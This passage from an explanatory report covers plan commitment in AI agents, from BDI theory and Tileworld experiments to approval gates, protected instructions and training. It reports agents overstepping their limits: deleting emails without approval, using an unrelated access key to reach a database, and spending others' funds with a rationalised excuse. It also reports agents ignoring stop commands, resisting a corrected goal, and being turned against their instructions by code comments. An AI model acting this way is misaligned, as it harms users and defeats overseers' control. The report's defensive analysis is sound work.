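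For the agent with the customer records, deleting the duplicates now conflicts with waiting for the manager, so the filter would remove that option however attractive it looked. One of the exceptions might be that customers are being charged twice because of the duplicates. If the agent found evidence of this, it would reconsider whether to wait and might look for someone else who could approve the deletion.

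The researchers call an agent cautious if it reconsiders its plan when an incompatible option comes up, and bold if it carries on. They illustrate when each is worthwhile with Rosie, an imaginary robot that sets off to repair a computer display by replacing its picture tube.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
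| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, because deciding takes longer than the improvement is worth |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, because the plan stays the same |
| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No, because a quick comparison would have been worthwhile |
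| A spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | Carries on | Yes, because comparing them would have delayed important work |

No setting of the filter avoids every mistake. The more willing Rosie is to reconsider its plans, the more time it will waste on pointless comparisons, but if it is less willing, it will miss more good alternatives. A filter that reopened plans only when a change was worthwhile would have to determine that first, which would leave nothing to deliberate about. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own threshold, raising it after too much fruitless deliberation and lowering it after too many missed opportunities.

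### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents* (for belief, desire and intention), faced the same problem in air traffic control. Their system, OASIS, then under test at Sydney airport, sequenced arriving aircraft and worked out instructions for their pilots. If it followed decision theory and chose again every time the wind changed, the wind might change again before it finished calculating. An ordinary program would run to the end without reassessing, and might pursue a landing time that the aircraft could no longer meet.

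Their solution was to store the chosen course of action as an intention, together with a condition for giving it up. They distinguish agents by what can meet that condition:

- A blindly committed agent rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intention, and stops only when it believes it has succeeded.
- A single-minded agent lets its beliefs change, so it also stops if it comes to believe that success is impossible.
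- An open-minded agent lets its desires change too, so it also stops if it no longer wants the result.

Suppose the system intends to land flight QF001 at 19:00.

| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is late but can make up the time | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention |
| A headwind makes 19:00 impossible | Keeps telling the pilot to speed up | Drops the intention | Drops the intention |
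| 19:00 is still possible, but controllers now want the slot for a flight with a sick passenger | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention | Drops the intention |
| The aircraft lands at 19:00 | Stops | Stops | Stops |

Single-minded commitment resembles the simplest version of Cohen and Levesque's logic, and open-minded commitment the version in which a goal depends on the reason for it. Open-minded commitment looks the most sensible, but it lets an agent drop a plan when its desires change, and almost any text that a language model reads might change them. In the coding experiments by Saebo and colleagues, for example, comments in the code were enough to make GPT-5 mini violate its instructions. Rao and Georgeff do not claim that one strategy is right for every agent.

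### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How much commitment helps an agent is partly an empirical question. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated grid built to study it, where a robot pushes tiles into holes to score points. Holes and other objects appear and disappear while the robot thinks, and the experimenter controls how fast this happens.

Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, explains how the robot decided which hole to fill. In the more sophisticated version, it estimated the value of a hole as

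value = points / (distance from robot to hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles it needs).

The robot used a simpler test to decide whether to reconsider its current target. It did so if a new hole was worth over v points more than the target, where v was a set threshold.

Suppose the robot is heading for a 60-point hole four squares away, and the one tile it needs is three squares from the hole. The hole's value is 60/(4 + 6), or 6. A 100-point hole then appears 30 squares away, with its tile ten squares from it, for a value of 100/(30 + 20), or 2. If v is 20, the robot stops to deliberate because the new hole's score is more than 20 points higher, then keeps its original target because that hole has the higher value. If v is 50, the robot carries on without deliberating.

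In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered at fixed intervals. The cautious agent reconsidered at every tick of the clock, the bold agent only after completing its current plan, and others at intervals in between. According to Cariani, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. (Cariani would rather call the bold agents "stubborn", since never reconsidering is not especially bold.)

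The time spent planning also matters. Suppose a hole is 20 steps away, each step takes one tick and making a plan takes two. A bold agent that plans once arrives after 22 ticks, while a cautious agent that plans before every step takes 60. If the hole lasts for 40 ticks, only the bold agent fills it. But if the hole disappears after five ticks, the bold agent keeps walking for another 17, while the cautious agent notices within about three. If planning took no time, the cautious agent could check at every step and still arrive after 20 ticks.

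Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to refuel and could earn extra points by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. It tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it perceived.

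On average, the most committed agent scored higher than the least committed at every rate of change, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a faster world, more options come up and there is less time to think about them, so ignoring some of them helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each missed opportunity does more harm.

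In Pollack's experiment, unlike Kinny and Georgeff's, cautious agents never outperformed firm ones, even in the fastest-changing worlds. One likely reason is that Pollack's agents used a filter with exceptions for options that looked important enough, while Kinny and Georgeff's reconsidered at set intervals. A firm agent is at less of a disadvantage in a fast-changing world if it can still respond to important changes. The two Tileworlds also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that the filter explains the different results.

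These results don't transfer directly to language model agents. When Tileworld agents reconsider badly, the main harm is wasted time. A language model computes new probabilities for every token anyway, so a sentence or two of reconsideration adds little computation. The greater danger is that its own reasoning will lead it to abandon a good plan.

### When to reopen a plan

A simple formula can combine the cost of thinking with the risk of dropping a good plan. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An agent should reopen its plan if

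pG > c + (1 − p)eL,

where:

- p is the probability that the plan has gone bad
- G is the gain from fixing a bad plan
- c is the cost of thinking about it
- e is the probability that the agent will wrongly drop the plan if it is still good
- L is the loss from dropping a good plan.

The left side is the expected benefit of reconsidering, and the right side is its expected cost. Suppose G is 100, c is 1, e is 0.05 and L is 60. If p, the chance that the plan has gone bad, is 2%, the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 60, or 3.94, so the agent should keep going. If p is 30%, the benefit is 30 and the cost is 3.1, so it should reconsider. The two sides are equal when p is about 4%.

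That threshold depends heavily on how well the agent reconsiders. If temptation or a persuasive comment would make it drop a good plan half the time, e is 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 24%. This is one way to express Holton's case for not reopening a resolution. The less an agent can trust its judgment in the moment, the stronger its evidence should be before it reconsiders a plan. The formula also assumes that the agent always finds the fix when the plan is bad. An agent with poor judgment may not, which would raise the threshold further.

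If an agent had to work out p and G carefully before every step, it would already be doing most of the deliberation that the rule is supposed to save. Cariani raises this objection to a related proposal, that an agent should reconsider when another option is desirable enough. The agent would have to deliberate to establish how desirable that option is overall.

Cariani also examines a rule that compares a rough estimate of the value of keeping the plan with one of the value of deliberating. In Tileworld, the agent keeps its target unless the target is further away than

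average distance to any square / number of new holes since it last deliberated.

If the average distance is ten squares and two new holes have appeared, the result is 5, so an agent whose target is six squares away should reconsider. With only one new hole, the result is 10, and the agent should carry on. The calculation is quick, but it ignores how many points the new holes are worth and how close they are.

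Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider its plan when an incompatible option is valuable enough on some feature the agent can check with almost no effort. In Tileworld, the feature could be the number of points a hole is worth. For the agent with the customer records, it could be a database field that shows which customers have paid twice. A developer still has to choose which features count and how large a difference is enough.

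### Putting the plan into code

Agiollo and Omicini note that in most BDI systems, a programmer writes the plans in advance and the agent only selects among them. A language model agent can write a plan for a task that no programmer foresaw, but it often lacks an advantage of classical agents because nobody has checked the plan. Agiollo and Omicini also agree with other researchers who complain that developers building agents on machine learning increasingly treat explicit beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary.

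Nowaczyk proposes restoring these parts in the software around the model. The model may suggest a plan, but separate software decides whether to adopt it, perhaps after a feasibility check or a person's approval. The system then carries out the steps unless a specific event, such as new evidence or a failed precondition, reopens the plan. This puts the filter and its exceptions in the harness. Nowaczyk argues for the design but doesn't test it.

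The best evidence for plans as control flow comes from the experiments by Oota and colleagues. Agents often abandoned their declared order of steps when the plan was only in their context, but they kept to it when code enforced it. Such code prevents an agent from skipping or reordering steps, whether it would do so because of a trained response or because it has lost track of the plan.

But code doesn't control what the model does *within* a step. If the delete tool is available while the agent is compiling its list of duplicates, the agent can delete them then. Developers can reduce this risk by providing only the tools that each step needs. Code also can't add a safeguard that the plan leaves out, so if the agent never planned to ask the manager, the program will carry out the plan without the manager's approval.

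Keeping steps in order also doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches the last one. In the household game, Oota and colleagues limited how many actions an agent could take. With a fixed plan, the three models completed every step in only 54% to 73% of tasks. If an agent deletes the duplicates but runs out of actions before checking that customers can still log in, it has followed its plan in the right order but may have left some customers locked out.

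### Keeping instructions out of the summary

The simplest way to keep an agent from losing an instruction through compaction is to store the instruction where compaction can't remove it. The harness can keep it in a file and insert it into every request, as Anthropic advises, or keep the current plan in a separate record. If Summer Yue's account of her inbox is right, this would have kept her instruction in the agent's context when it started deleting emails.

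Keeping an instruction in view prevents an agent from forgetting it but does not force the agent to obey. When Liu and colleagues tested four models in 2026, regular reminders of the plan clearly raised compliance in only one. An agent that remembers its plan can still override it or receive instructions that conflict with it.

A developer could measure the benefit of a protected file by forcing compaction at the same point in many runs, keeping the approval step in the file in half of them and relying on the summary to preserve it in the rest. Any difference in unapproved deletions would show how much of the problem came from the agent forgetting the step.

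Protected instructions can also outlast their purpose. "Ask Maria before deleting anything" is useless once Maria leaves the company, and an agent that keeps emailing her shows something close to blind commitment. Designers should therefore store each instruction with a record of who may change it and when it lapses, much as intentions in BDI systems have conditions for dropping them.

### Approval gates

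An approval gate is a check outside the model that holds certain tool calls until someone with authority approves them. If Antigravity had put a gate on file edits, the agent could still have written its question and its edit in the same message, but the software would have held the edit until the user replied.

An approval gate stops an unauthorised deletion whether the agent overrode its plan, lost the instruction or mistook the live database for a test copy. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the organisation's policy, not the model's reading of the request, determine which tools need approval. Otherwise, the misjudgment that leads an agent to act could also convince it that the action doesn't need approval.

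In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's 2026 tests, a gate of this kind still let through roughly one unsafe action in ten and held up some authorised ones. They describe the balance between safety and usefulness as adjustable, so a company could use a stricter gate for payments than for calendar entries.

A gate that inspects each call separately can also miss harm caused by a combination of calls. The researchers cite work showing that individually safe tool calls can cause damage in sequence because no step checks whether the previous one worked. For example, exporting customer records to a new table and then emptying the old one might each pass inspection, but if the export failed silently, the second call would destroy the only copy.

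An agent may also get around a gate by reaching the same result another way. The PocketOS agent used an access key unrelated to its task, so a gate on its usual database tool might not have stopped it. A gate is more reliable in the system that holds the data, which can block any unapproved deletion, whichever program requests it.

Some gates check where a request came from. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe FIDES, a system that labels data by how trustworthy it is and blocks sensitive tool calls that depend on untrusted data. This could limit the harm from a malicious comment in a web page or code file, which might otherwise lead an agent to drop its plan.

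In Nowaczyk's running example, an agent looks after the batteries of a fleet of autonomous vehicles. When a battery overheats, the model may suggest a cause and a remedy, but a gateway first checks the proposed command and simulates its effects. If the predicted risk is high enough, the software allows a reversible reduction in power and alerts a person. If any check fails, it does nothing to the vehicle and passes the case to a person with a short explanation. The agent can therefore respond to an urgent problem without being given the power to take drastic action.

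### Time to think and training to follow through

Gates stop actions that the model has already chosen, but developers can also try to improve the choice, for example by letting the model reason between reading a tool's output and acting on it. This should help most with impetuous lapses, where an agent acts before considering its plan. Okcu and colleagues found in 2026 that a model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better after it had reasoned, though part of that improvement may come from how they measured it.

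Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a better decision. Oota and colleagues had models choose among four ways of organising a plan, with and without thinking first. In the household game, thinking lowered DeepSeek-V4's success from 72.1% to 65.6% and raised Gemma's from 56.0% to 59.7%. On bug fixing, it made almost no difference for either of the models they tested both ways. These results concern how models choose a plan, not whether they keep to it, but they give little reason to expect thinking alone to help consistently.

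An agent can also reason its way to an excuse, as OpenAI's research model did when it spent someone else's test funds. A prompt that asks "Which step of the plan are you on, and has its condition been met?" gives an agent less room to rationalise than one that asks whether it should proceed. The agent could still answer wrongly, or answer correctly and then act against its answer.

Training addresses the source of an override more directly, because it can teach the agent to follow its plan. The simplest method would be to reward runs in which the agent carried out its plan, but this risks producing a blindly committed agent. Whenever the plan happened to be good, an agent that ignored new evidence would earn the same reward as one that considered the evidence and kept to the plan. Soubki and colleagues showed in 2026 that training can spread a trait that merely accompanies success.

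A developer could avoid this by training on pairs of tasks, similar to those *AgentAbstain* uses for testing. In one task, something tempting or irrelevant happens but the plan stays sound. In the other, the agent learns a fact that makes the plan wrong. The agent earns the reward only if it keeps the plan in the first task and revises it in the second.

Even then, the lesson may not carry over to unfamiliar settings. Aggarwal's small model learned when to hold back, but lost much of that ability when it had to answer in a rigid format. Putting examples in the prompt takes fewer resources than training. Oota and colleagues found that examples improved models' choices of how to organise their plans by 3 to 16 percentage points in the household game, but by about 5 points at most elsewhere. This doesn't show whether examples also help a model keep to a plan.

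### The cost of firmness

An agent that keeps to its plans will also keep to bad ones. Oota and colleagues have one program that follows a fixed plan to the end and another that revises the remaining steps after each one. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate with the fixed plan and the second is the rate with revision.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
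| ALFWorld | 55.6% / 63.3% | 55.0% / 66.2% | 51.5% / 55.0% |
| Mind2Web | 4.8% / 5.3% | 3.6% / 3.2% | 14.7% / 11.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.2% / 39.5% | 30.3% / 23.9% | 24.7% / 17.0% |
| WebArena | 37.2% / 38.9% | 36.4% / 31.5% | 29.0% / 36.4% |

Revising the plan did better than keeping it fixed in seven of the twelve comparisons and worse in five, though some of the differences are too small to mean much. Revising helped all three models in the household game, where an agent often has to search several places before it finds an object. On bug fixing, it lowered Qwen's and Gemma's success by six to eight points.

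One possible explanation is that these two models sometimes replaced good steps with worse ones, which would correspond to a high value of e in the formula for reopening plans. But the two programs differ in other ways, including the length of their plans, so the cause could lie elsewhere. Either way, no single degree of firmness suited every model and task, as Pollack and Ringuette expected of Tileworld.

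A firm agent may also be slow to accept correction, like the models that kept trading for profit after Menon and colleagues gave them a new goal. Training an agent to resist distractions could make this worse if the agent learns to treat a user's correction as a distraction.

Designers can reduce the problem by making some departures from a plan much easier than others. With G at 100, c at 1 and e at 0.05, the earlier formula gives very different thresholds for pausing a plan and dropping an approval step. An agent that pauses a sound plan by mistake can soon resume, so L might be only 5, and the agent should consider pausing once there is about a 1% chance that the plan has gone bad. If it wrongly drops an approval step, it might destroy data that takes 1,200 minutes to restore. With L at 1,200, it should consider dropping the step only once that chance reaches about 38%. Like the earlier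 calculation about asking, this one applies only where the manager hasn't reserved the decision.

It should therefore be hard for a waiting agent to start acting, and easy to stop it once it has. Software can enforce both. An approval gate holds the deletion until the manager replies, and a stop button in the harness can end the run without relying on the model to obey a message. Yue's agent kept running after she typed commands telling it to stop.
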